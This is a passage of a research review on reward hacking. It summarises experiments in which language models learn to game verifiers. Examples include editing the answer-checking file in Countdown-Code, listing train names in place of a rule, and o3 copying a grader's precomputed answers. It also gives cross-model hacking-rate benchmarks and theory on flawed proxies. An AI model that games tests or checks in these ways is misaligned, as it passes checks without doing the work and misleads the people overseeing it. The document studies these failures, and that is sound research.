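The experimenters had made hacking easy to learn, however. They chose coding tasks they knew were hackable, built some to allow as many kinds of exploit as possible, and changed the mix of tasks during training to encourage exploration. Even so, Kimi, which started with a lower tendency to hack than GPT-OSS, found no exploits in one of the task collections. The experiment shows that large models can find flaws unaided when there are many, which is compatible with EleutherAI's failure to get the same result from smaller Qwen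 models.

### Bad examples in earlier training

In *Countdown-Code*, the model must use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target number. It can also edit the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer, so it can earn the reward without solving the problem. The true reward is easy to compute by checking the arithmetic against the original problem.

The researchers first trained eight open models on this task by reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up hacking in about 60 percent of its attempts. The other six got better at arithmetic, although the loophole was available throughout.

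Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. The researchers did this with solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2 percent, had passed by cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it could not find a correct solution.

After this fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever hacked. But most of the models that had not learned to hack before started hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate was 96 percent when it always gave its most likely answer and 85 percent when its answers included some randomness. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

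When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned without the cheating examples and then put through the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems. This is strong evidence that the few bad examples caused the hacking.

The number of bad examples it takes to make a model hack seems to vary. In a separate test, the researchers used 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models whose hacking rate had earlier stayed below 20 percent, reached about 80 percent with each of the three mixtures. It started hacking sooner when the mixture contained more hacks.

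The hacking also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers used another language model to flag solutions written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Among solutions that passed, the share flagged rose from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Agreement between the flags and human labels was only moderate to substantial.

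### Weak tests that nobody planted

Researchers who wanted to study hacking created all the flaws discussed so far. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studies a natural proxy, the original tests for a set of short Python problems called MBPP. There are about three of these tests per problem. One group of models earned reward for passing them, and another for passing a separate set of about 100 tests per problem. The main experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, with five 400-step training runs for each set of tests.

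Training on the weak tests rewarded some wrong programs but didn't make them more common. Early in training, 14.5 percent of the rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, and late in training 15.2 percent did. Only about half of those were actually wrong, or roughly 7 percent of all rewarded programs. The share did not grow in two other small models either, even when training ran for 800 steps, although the experiment on one of them could easily have missed a modest rise.

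The weak tests also did little harm to the models' performance on new problems. The Qwen models trained on the larger set of tests did only 0.2 percentage points better (90 percent confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7).

The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, which suggests that the tests accepted existing mistakes rather than leading the models to learn new ones. The mistakes were also hard to reuse. On the problem where the most wrong programs passed, all 55 were different. A bug that happens to pass three tests on one problem doesn't help on the next, so training has less chance to reinforce it than a method that defeats the verifier on every problem.

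Whether training finds a natural flaw seems to depend on whether the exploit can be reused across problems. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule for the direction, such as one based on the colour of the cars. Researchers usually check whether such a rule labels the given trains correctly, because there are many ways to write a correct rule. But a list of the trains that head east also passes, and a model can write one for any problem of this kind.

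Helff and colleagues detected these lists of names by renaming the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule. They then trained two copies of the open model Olmo 3 7B for about 500 steps, one with the usual check and one with the renaming check.

When the model was trained with the usual check, its rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the usual check's reward kept climbing while the stricter check's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. If Helff and colleagues had stopped at step 200, they would have seen nothing wrong with the usual check. The copy trained with the stricter check showed almost no gap between the two rewards. They did only one run of each kind, so hacking might start earlier or later in a repeat.

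*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar contrast in mathematics, where models learned to exploit verifiers that were fine-tuned language models, but not a verifier that applied fixed rules.

### When the honest solution never appears

In the experiments above, the risk was that the model would find an exploit. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) describe the opposite problem in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where the exploit comes first and the model never tries the intended behaviour. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text for language models. In the puzzles relevant here, they call the proxy reward "observed" and the true reward "hidden".

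One puzzle is a miniature boat race. The agent earns observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and hidden reward for making progress round the track. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

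Before training, these models did badly on both rewards and had no such gap, so reinforcement learning produced the hacking. Çağatan and Zhao say the models found the exploit at once and never produced a full lap for training to reinforce. Stronger encouragement to explore didn't fix a similar failure in another puzzle, where the models tried more options at first but then settled on the same shortcut.

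Completing laps may also have added little to the observed reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the puzzle and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. If its observed reward is comparable with those of the trained models, completing laps earned only about two points more than going back and forth.

The prompt may also have caused the hacking, since it listed the available moves but not the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. They did not report training a model with that instruction. Developers normally tell a model what a task is for, so hacking may be less likely in practice than in this experiment.

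### What could explain the differences

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Task | Models | Flaw | Help towards hacking | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 coding problems | Qwen 3 8B and 14B | 26 planted types | Hints in the problems | Little or no hacking |
| Varied coding tasks | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | Many types | Tasks chosen to encourage exploration | Frequent hacking |
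| Arithmetic with an editable check | Eight small open models | Planted | None | Two of eight hacked |
| The same | Six that had resisted | Planted | 1.2 percent bad examples | Up to 96 percent |
| Short Python problems | Three models, 1 to 1.5B | Natural weak tests | None | No growth |
| Rules about trains | Olmo 3 7B | Natural check of labels | None | Hacking from about step 250 |
| Boat race in text | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B | Planted | None | Hacking at every size |

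Whether training finds a flaw probably depends partly on how likely a hack is to appear at all. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of 32 problems per training step. In 400 steps it makes 102,400 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 is a hack, about ten hacks will appear during training. If one in a million is, the chance of seeing any is about 10 percent. Two models that show no hacks in a test of 100 attempts could therefore behave very differently in training.

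The difficulty of the honest solution also matters because of how these models learn. Several of the experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts a problem several times and each attempt's reward counts relative to the others, usually by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

If one attempt in a group of eight is a successful hack and the other seven fail, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the hack scores (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6. If six of the other attempts are correct solutions and one fails, the average is 0.875 and the hack scores about 0.4. If all seven are correct, it scores zero. The same hack therefore gets about seven times as much reinforcement on a problem the model can't solve as on one it usually can.

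Finished models also hacked more on hard problems. When Helff and colleagues tested such models on their train puzzles, 458 of the 498 hacks they counted came from the harder half. But several weak models failed most of the hard puzzles without hacking any, so some ability to find the exploit seems necessary too. GPT-5 mini never hacked on its lowest reasoning setting, but hacked 32 of the 1,000 puzzles on the medium setting and more than 80 on the highest.

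Behavior learned in earlier training may explain why models of similar ability differ so much in how often they hack. A model trained on a few examples of hacks is more likely to produce one, and reinforcement learning can then make it common. The experiment that removed such examples supports this directly. It is less clear why GPT-OSS hacked more readily than Qwen, since neither model's full training data is public.

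*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training raises the verifier's reward while making answers less correct. It also proposes a correction that requires checking some answers during training. A developer who checks no answers could see the reward rise whether the answers were becoming more or less correct.

### Hacking rates of finished models

Testing finished models is much cheaper than training new ones, so more figures are available for finished models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as searching log files, building a data pipeline and making a program run faster. The models could run commands and edit files. Thaman copied the set-up of common public tests, where the model can access some of the grading material, and says the benchmark contains no extra planted weaknesses.

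The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All the models faced the same tasks with the same flaws, so the rate depends on the model as well as the proxy. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but whose later training relied less on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 percent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

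Changing the tasks also had a large effect. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and checked intermediate steps more strictly, the average rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent. The models completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8 percent, down from 83.2). The initial 6.5 percent is higher than the 4.6 percent average of the 13 published rates, so it probably covers a different mix of runs.

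Thaman's rates count some behaviour that would not be reward hacking under a strict definition. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. The answers were correct, but the run counted as an exploit because the model had skipped the work. The smallest rates should also be treated with caution. Thaman describes ten instances of each kind of task per model, with six steps each, so a single exploit in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7 percent. Some rates for a single kind of task are as low as 0.3 percent, which isn't possible with 60 steps unless the results were weighted further.

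Rates also varied by task, ranging for o3 from 7.5 percent on data pipelines to 14.5 percent on making programs faster. Thaman notes that METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, had reported similar behaviour from o3 in 2025 on tasks involving timing or measurement.

Thaman made the tasks harder to complete without exploits but left the possible exploits unchanged. A typical success without exploits took 23 tool calls, up from 12 on the standard tasks. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models.

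The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a wider range of behaviour, which it calls cheating. This includes any action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, such as searching the web for an answer or attacking the wrong system, so its rates are not comparable with Thaman's. Every model AISI had tested for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, ranging from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

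Newer models did better on a benchmark that the AI security company Gray Swan released on 1 December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, 0.8 percent, and gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the worst results as 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

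Gray Swan's own announcement (2026) differs slightly, giving a range of 0.7 to 9.5 percent for the OpenAI and Anthropic models with the lowest rates. Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI companies, but says it pays for its public ones itself and keeps full control over the findings.

With 25 scenarios, small differences near the top of the ranking may mean little. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always hacked one and never hacked the others would score 4 percent, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A single scenario can't explain the gap between 4 and 50 percent, however.

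A low hacking rate in a finished model doesn't show that training on the same tasks would be safe. The models in the *Countdown-Code* experiment hardly ever hacked when reinforcement learning began, but some hacked most of the time by the end. Low rates can also add up in ordinary use. If an agent hacks 0.8 percent of the time and meets 100 separate opportunities, it has about a 55 percent chance of hacking at least once.

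## Which features of a proxy predict failure

The table below puts the main rates side by side.

| Study | Source of the proxy | Test for hacking | Unit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | Published driving papers | A crash scores above staying parked | Reward function | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Pan and colleagues | Researchers studying misspecification | True reward falls as networks grow | Proxy | 5 of 9 (56%) |
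| Booth and colleagues | 30 people with an hour each | The best policy for the proxy falls short on the true reward | Reward function | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| *When LLM Reward Design Fails* | First drafts by Claude Haiku | The agent fails to solve the puzzle | Training run | About 42% |
| Rajan | Tests in R2E-Gym | A wrong patch passes | Task | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Shihab | Games, simulated robots and purpose-built traps | Experts label the episode as hacking | Episode | 21.3% of 2,156 |
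| Karwowski and colleagues | Random blends | True reward falls from its peak | Optimised proxy | 19.3% of 30,400 |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Original tests for short Python problems | A rewarded program is wrong | Rewarded program | About 7% |
| Thaman | A copy of common public test set-ups | The run contains an exploit | Run | 0 to 13.9%, by model |

The rates are hard to compare because the source of the proxy, the test and the unit all differ between rows. Booth and colleagues, for example, found about twice Rajan's rate, but they counted any shortfall by a perfect optimiser, while Rajan gave a model one attempt to write a wrong patch. Proofs and single-study comparisons that change one thing are better guides to what makes a proxy fail.

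### Attributes the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions an agent does unlimited harm if its proxy leaves out anything the designer cares about. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and the designer's utility rises with each of them. The proxy rises with some and ignores at least one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the agent keeps improving the proxy until its score is as close as possible to the maximum.

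If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. It assumes that, for any level of utility, no attribute can rise or fall without limit among the achievable states that are at least that good. Any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

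The condition fails if the designer loses nothing by trading one attribute for another indefinitely. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and can be at most 10, an agent could raise one attribute to a million and lower the other to almost minus a million, and utility would still be 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, an agent can increase some incomplete proxy as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

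They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. None of the four values can be negative, and their squares can sum to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are the easiest to measure, so the proxy is their sum. Suppose these two start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7.

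| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first half of the optimisation raises both the proxy and utility. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers utility by 1.86, leaving utility below its starting value.

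The pandemic reward without political cost and the highway merge both fit this pattern. The pacifist run in Riverraid doesn't, because the game score rose even though the proxy left out the points for destroying enemies. Those agents were probably far from the limit of what was possible in the game, and an agent that far from the limit can improve several things at once. The theorem describes the end point of optimisation and doesn't predict how soon harm begins.

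NeurIPS 2020 reviewers also asked how far the results apply to real systems. Every practical reward leaves something out, so omission alone can't separate good proxies from bad ones. A designer would learn more by asking how far the missing attribute can fall and whether the agent gains by letting it fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer can avoid the loss, at least in theory, by updating the proxy at regular intervals as the world changes.

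### Bonuses for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

Suppose an agent riding a bicycle starts 100 metres from its goal and earns a point for each metre it gets closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points. Riding in a loop that goes from 100 metres away to 80 metres and back earns 20 points a lap, so six laps earn more than reaching the goal.

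Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a bonus must take to avoid this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives

bonus = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bicycle now loses a point for each metre it moves away.

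| Move | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m to 90 m | 10 | 10 |
| 90 m to 80 m | 10 | 10 |
| 80 m to 90 m | 0 | −10 |
| 90 m to 100 m | 0 | −10 |
| Whole lap | 20 | 0 |

With discounting, the bonus at step *t* contributes γ^(*t*+1)Φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − γ^*t*Φ(*s*ₜ) to the return. The next step subtracts the amount this step added, so in an endless run everything cancels except −Φ(*s*₀), the potential of the starting state. Every policy that starts there therefore gets the same total bonus. If the run ends, the discounted potential of the last state also remains, so the designer should set the potential of all end states to zero.

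Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes the best policy, and that any other kind changes it in at least some environments. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses of other kinds.

Some of the failures in Hungry-Thirsty have the same cause. Several participants gave the agent points for every step on which it was not thirsty, and it stayed at the water. With a potential of 0.5 for not being thirsty, the agent would have gained 0.5 points for quenching its thirst and lost them when the thirst returned, so drinking repeatedly would have earned it almost nothing. The language model that rewarded every step forward in a gridworld made the same mistake. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same risk in robot soccer, where bonuses for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

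A designer can check for this fault on paper by asking whether the agent can collect a bonus, return to where it was and collect it again. Few other features predict such a specific failure. But a potential-based bonus only preserves the behavior that was already optimal under the reward it is added to. In the boat race, the points for hitting targets were part of the game's own score, so adding such a bonus would have left circling just as attractive.

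### Distance from the setting the designer had in mind

People check a reward in a few settings and then use it in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence about the true reward, and should remember which setting the designer wrote it for. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that work well in that setting:

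P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β*V*)

Here *V* is the average true reward the designer expects an agent following the proxy to earn in the original setting, and β is higher for more skilful designers. The agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward given the proxy.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and has only ever seen lawns and dirt paths. The robot later comes across lava. A true reward that penalises lava by 10 points and one that ignores it have the same *V*, because there was no lava in the original setting. The proxy therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

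A robot that doesn't know whether lava is harmful can plan for the worst case. If it loses a point for each step, a four-step shortcut across one square of lava scores −4 if lava is harmless and −14 if it isn't. An eight-step detour scores −8 either way, so the robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small maps. The original maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the new ones were 5 percent lava. They counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. In a version meant to imitate reward hacking, the robot had two sensors that always agreed on the original maps, but on the new maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each square.

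The robot that reasoned about its designer entered lava less often than the one that optimized the proxy as written. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The failure rates mean little outside the experiment because the experimenters placed the lava themselves and, in the simpler versions, drew the proxies at random.

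The experiments with human designers are better evidence that a new setting makes failure more likely. In the Hungry-Thirsty environment, moving the food and water from adjacent to opposite corners almost halved the number of valid rewards. The rewards and the test stayed the same, so the change of setting must explain the difference.

A proxy can also fail in the setting it was designed for, as average speed did in the highway merge. Inverse reward design could make this case worse, because it assumes that the behaviour a proxy produces in the original setting is roughly what the designer wanted. An agent that found that parking on the ramp maximises average speed would treat this as evidence that the designer wants cars to park there.

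Caution also makes a robot miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava.

### Dense and well-aligned rewards

A dense reward gives the agent feedback at most steps, while a sparse one does so only occasionally, such as when it reaches a goal. In the study of 15,247 training episodes, Shihab reports that dense rewards lead to less hacking, but the evidence for this is weak.

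Three experts labelled 2,156 of the study's episodes, and the six automatic detectors had a precision of 78.4 percent against these labels. Shihab counted each of the other 13,091 episodes as hacking if at least three of the detectors flagged it. Shihab acknowledges that this method is circular and treats the resulting rate of 23.7 percent as exploratory.

The 21.3 percent rate in the experts' sample isn't a rate for natural proxies either, because three of the 15 environments were built to provoke hacking. For the simulated robots, the true objective was energy efficiency, so a robot that earned its reward by running fast but wasting energy could count as hacking.

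The claim about density comes from a separate experiment with 600 training runs in five custom environments. Shihab varied three features of the reward, each at two levels.

| Change to the reward | Change in hacking frequency (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Closer alignment with the true objective | −31.2 |
| Dense instead of sparse | −18.7 |
| More complex | +9.4 |

It is almost true by definition that hacking will be more common when the proxy starts out less aligned with the true reward, because hacking means that the two diverge.

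The effect of density is more surprising, since frequent bonuses caused the failures of the bicycle agent and many of the Hungry-Thirsty agents. But agents often fail to learn from sparse rewards, and one of the six detectors flags unusual sequences of actions, which an agent that has learned nothing might well produce. If the labels in this experiment came from the detectors, some of the extra "hacking" under sparse rewards could be a failure to learn. The paper doesn't give the reward functions, so readers can't check what made a reward dense.

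Some of the study's other figures are hard to reconcile. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten repeats would make 750 training runs averaging about 20 episodes each, but hacking reportedly emerged between episodes 200 and 800.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) replaced their paper in January 2026 with a version that has a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, and a rewritten abstract. The new version presents a method for detecting when a system exploits weaknesses in its evaluator. The density result was a main finding of the July 2025 version and is best cited as a claim of that version only.

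### Predicting failure before training

Training an agent on every draft of a reward is slow, so designers would like to spot a bad one in advance. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the agreement score from the Lunar Lander study, is one attempt. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same examples by their total reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

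(*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and *Q* is the number in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses a car as an example. A safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average.

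| Option | Average reward | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four options make six pairs. The rankings order five pairs the same way and reverse the pair of gambling and staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the crash penalty were 90 points, the gamble would average 0 and tie with staying parked, raising the coefficient to 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91. Any larger penalty would raise it to 1.

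The seven driving rewards that rated a crash above staying parked would each score only 0.33 on this measure. With three trips to rank (completed, parked and crashed), each would get one of the three pairs wrong.

Adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change the coefficient in an endless task if all the examples start under the same conditions. This is useful because the bonus doesn't change what the reward favours either.

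A study with 11 practitioners tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward function for Hungry-Thirsty. The participants saw 12 example runs, ranked by an expert, and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen function did better on the true reward than agents trained on the other.

| Information shown | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
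|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, plus a chart of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, 55 percent of the participants did no better than guessing, which would succeed half the time. With it, participants also decided in about half the time, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to rank the examples.

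A score that requires no training predicted fairly well which of two rewards would train better agents, but the conditions were favourable. The "expert" ranking came from the true reward, so it contained no human error, and the researchers chose which rewards to compare. Picking the better of two rewards is also easier than deciding whether either is safe.

The coefficient also depends on which examples people rank. In Hungry-Thirsty, 12 runs gave nearly the same scores as 1,200, but that environment is only a 4 × 4 grid. In the highway merge, average speed could score a perfect 1 if no example showed cars parked on the ramp. The researchers recommend including varied behaviour, and collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards.

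Testing a proxy on deliberately bad examples may be even more informative. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines language models that grade the steps of a mathematical argument, whose grades developers use as a reward for training other models. Rewording a correct solution hardly changed its grade, so a test using only correct solutions would have been reassuring. But the graders often missed errors that the researchers had inserted on purpose, which revealed the weakness before any model was trained on the grades. When the researchers then trained a model to maximise the grades, it earned almost perfect scores while getting less than 4 percent of the mathematics right.

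### Correlation, error type and optimisation power

A low correlation between the proxy and the true reward is a bad sign, as with the one negatively correlated pair in Pan and colleagues' study. The evidence on high correlations is mixed. The most closely correlated pairs in that study did no harm, but the pandemic proxy that left out political cost failed badly even though its correlation with the true reward was near 1 under ordinary policies.

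The likely reason is that some flaws show up in ordinary behaviour more often than others. Political cost hardly ever arises, but the flaw in the harmless traffic proxy was a small penalty for acceleration, and cars accelerate all the time. A high correlation is reassuring only if the sample includes behaviour on which the two rewards could differ. The angle between two reward functions doesn't depend on a sample of behaviour, but it predicted the size of Goodhart drops only weakly.

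The type of error in a proxy predicts failure less well than Pan and colleagues' results suggest. In their study, misweighted proxies failed less often than proxies with other errors, but the rewards that other people wrote often failed because of their weights, as in Hungry-Thirsty and the CARLA driving reward.

The recommendation example shows why the boundary between the two types matters little. Suppose the proxy now includes all four attributes but underweights community well-being, and the agent finds the state that maximizes it.

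| Weight on well-being | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 19.4 |
| 0.1 | 17.9 |
| 0 (omitted) | 17.3 |

Halving the weight does little damage, but a weight ten times too small is almost as bad as leaving the attribute out.

Stronger optimisation worsened results in the highway merge, with the mathematical graders, and in the train puzzles after about 250 steps. It improved results in the pacifist run, and in about four-fifths of the random cases it never lowered the true reward. Longer training on weak Python tests didn't increase the share of wrong programs. Stronger optimisation seems to do harm mainly when the proxy has a flaw that the agent can reach and exploit repeatedly.

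Comparisons between language models are harder to interpret, because more capable models can also solve more problems without hacking, and their developers may have trained them not to hack. GPT-5 mini hacked more train puzzles when it reasoned for longer, but some of the newest and most capable models have the lowest hacking rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. The GPT-5 mini comparison is the cleaner test of optimisation power because it varies the amount of reasoning within one model.
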